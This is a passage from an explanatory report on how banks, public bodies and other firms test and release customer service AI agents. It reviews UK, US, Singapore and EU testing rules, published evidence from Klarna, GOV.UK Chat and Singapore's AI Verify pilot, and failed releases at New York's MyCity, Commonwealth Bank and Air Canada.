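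These conditions protect participants but also affect what a test can show. The people who agree to take part may not be typical of later customers. The condition on reversing decisions works well for a refused loan, which the bank can reconsider, but less well for what an agent has already told someone.

Under the Act, these testing rules start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest, but it didn't propose delaying the testing rules.

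For a bank with an agent that answers questions and refunds fees, the differences between these rules are large:

| Rules | Do they cover the refund agent? | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| UK model risk statement | Probably, at banks that use their own models to set capital | Since May 2024 |
| US model risk guidance | No, because it excludes generative AI | Since April 2026 |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Yes | From October 2027 and October 2028 |
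| EU rules on real-world testing | No, unless the agent also does something high-risk, such as assessing credit | From August 2026 |

None of these rules sets a minimum success rate or a number of test conversations.

### What deployers have published

Companies and public bodies rarely publish the evidence they used to decide an agent was ready. Nubank's papers, which report offline failure rates and randomised live tests, are an exception among banks, and no insurer appears to have published anything comparable. Most announcements give a few favourable figures from after the release.

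Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for pay-later loans, gave more figures than most organisations. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers rated the assistant about as highly as they rated staff, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and the average time to resolve a request fell from 11 minutes to less than two.

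The fall in repeat enquiries is the most useful of these figures, because customers tend to come back when a quick chat hasn't solved their problem. But Klarna didn't explain how it made the comparisons, or whether staff kept the harder chats, which would make the assistant's results look better. The company also didn't publish any results from before the release, so outsiders can't tell how well its tests predicted the live figures.

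In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The case shows that a company can report good ratings, fewer repeat enquiries and faster service and later decide that its customer service wasn't good enough, though the first month's figures may still have been right.

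Public bodies have sometimes been more open about bad results. The UK's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions from the hundreds of thousands of pages on the government's website. After experts had checked its answers, about 1,000 members of the public tried it in late 2023. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

The team still decided the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases, the system stated false information as fact, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The team also noticed that some people underestimated the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. User ratings alone would not have revealed these problems.

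The team published these findings in January 2024 and continued testing instead of opening the chatbot to everyone. In November 2024 it began a larger trial, for up to 15,000 business users, with added safeguards against questions the system shouldn't answer. The first pilot affected the release decision, but its published results are less useful to outside readers because the team gave percentages for usefulness and satisfaction and only a general verdict on accuracy, which was the reason for holding back the release.

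In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to develop AI testing, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The organisations came from fields such as banking, healthcare and aviation. Each pair worked out how to test one real application.

The pairs found that the difficult part was often deciding what to test, because they could learn little from general benchmarks about the risks of a particular use. Suitable test data rarely existed, so they had to make it. They also recommended checking the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, and comparing model graders with human judgement before relying on them. Outside testing is closer than a product team's own QA to the independent validation that bank regulators want. But the pilot's reports are mainly about methods, so readers can't learn from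 them how often the applications failed.

MAS has also published case studies from banks and other financial firms in a toolkit, which Rajah & Tann Asia describes in *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. The toolkit is meant to show how to manage risk, not to show that a particular agent was ready for customers.

### Releases that went wrong

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, reported that the chatbot was telling them to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Ten Markup staff members got the same wrong answer about vouchers.

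The journalists knew the law and found this by asking ordinary questions that a landlord or shopkeeper would ask, without a simulated user or thousands of tests. Lawyers at the city's agencies could have done the same before the release, but the city doesn't appear to have published any test results that would show whether they did. It had labelled the chatbot a pilot and warned that some answers might be wrong. That warning is a weak safeguard, because people who use such a chatbot usually don't know the law well enough to spot a mistake.

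The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning. Eric Adams, then the mayor, defended this as the normal way to improve new technology. That argument would be stronger for a pilot with a small group of users and conditions for stopping it, but MyCity was open to everyone. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said he would shut it down to save money.

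Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a different mistake with a voice bot that answers customers' calls. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this at Australia's workplace tribunal. According to the union, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

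The bot may have worked as the bank intended. If it handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more calls for other reasons, staff would still have had to answer 1,000 more. The bank needed to know how many calls would reach staff with and without the bot over the same weeks, which it could have estimated by sending a random share of callers straight to staff. Testing the bot's answers could not have produced that figure. The public dispute was about staffing, so it is poor evidence that the bot gave customers bad service.

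The Air Canada case arose from a single chatbot answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But it linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not reduce a fare after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the claim.

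In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more reliable than another.

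The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. But the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's statements were accurate, and that reasoning would apply just as well to a newer agent. A dated record of tests comparing the chatbot's answers with the fare rules would have been relevant evidence of care, though it might not have changed the result. An overall success rate would have helped much less, because Moffatt's claim concerned one rule the chatbot got wrong.
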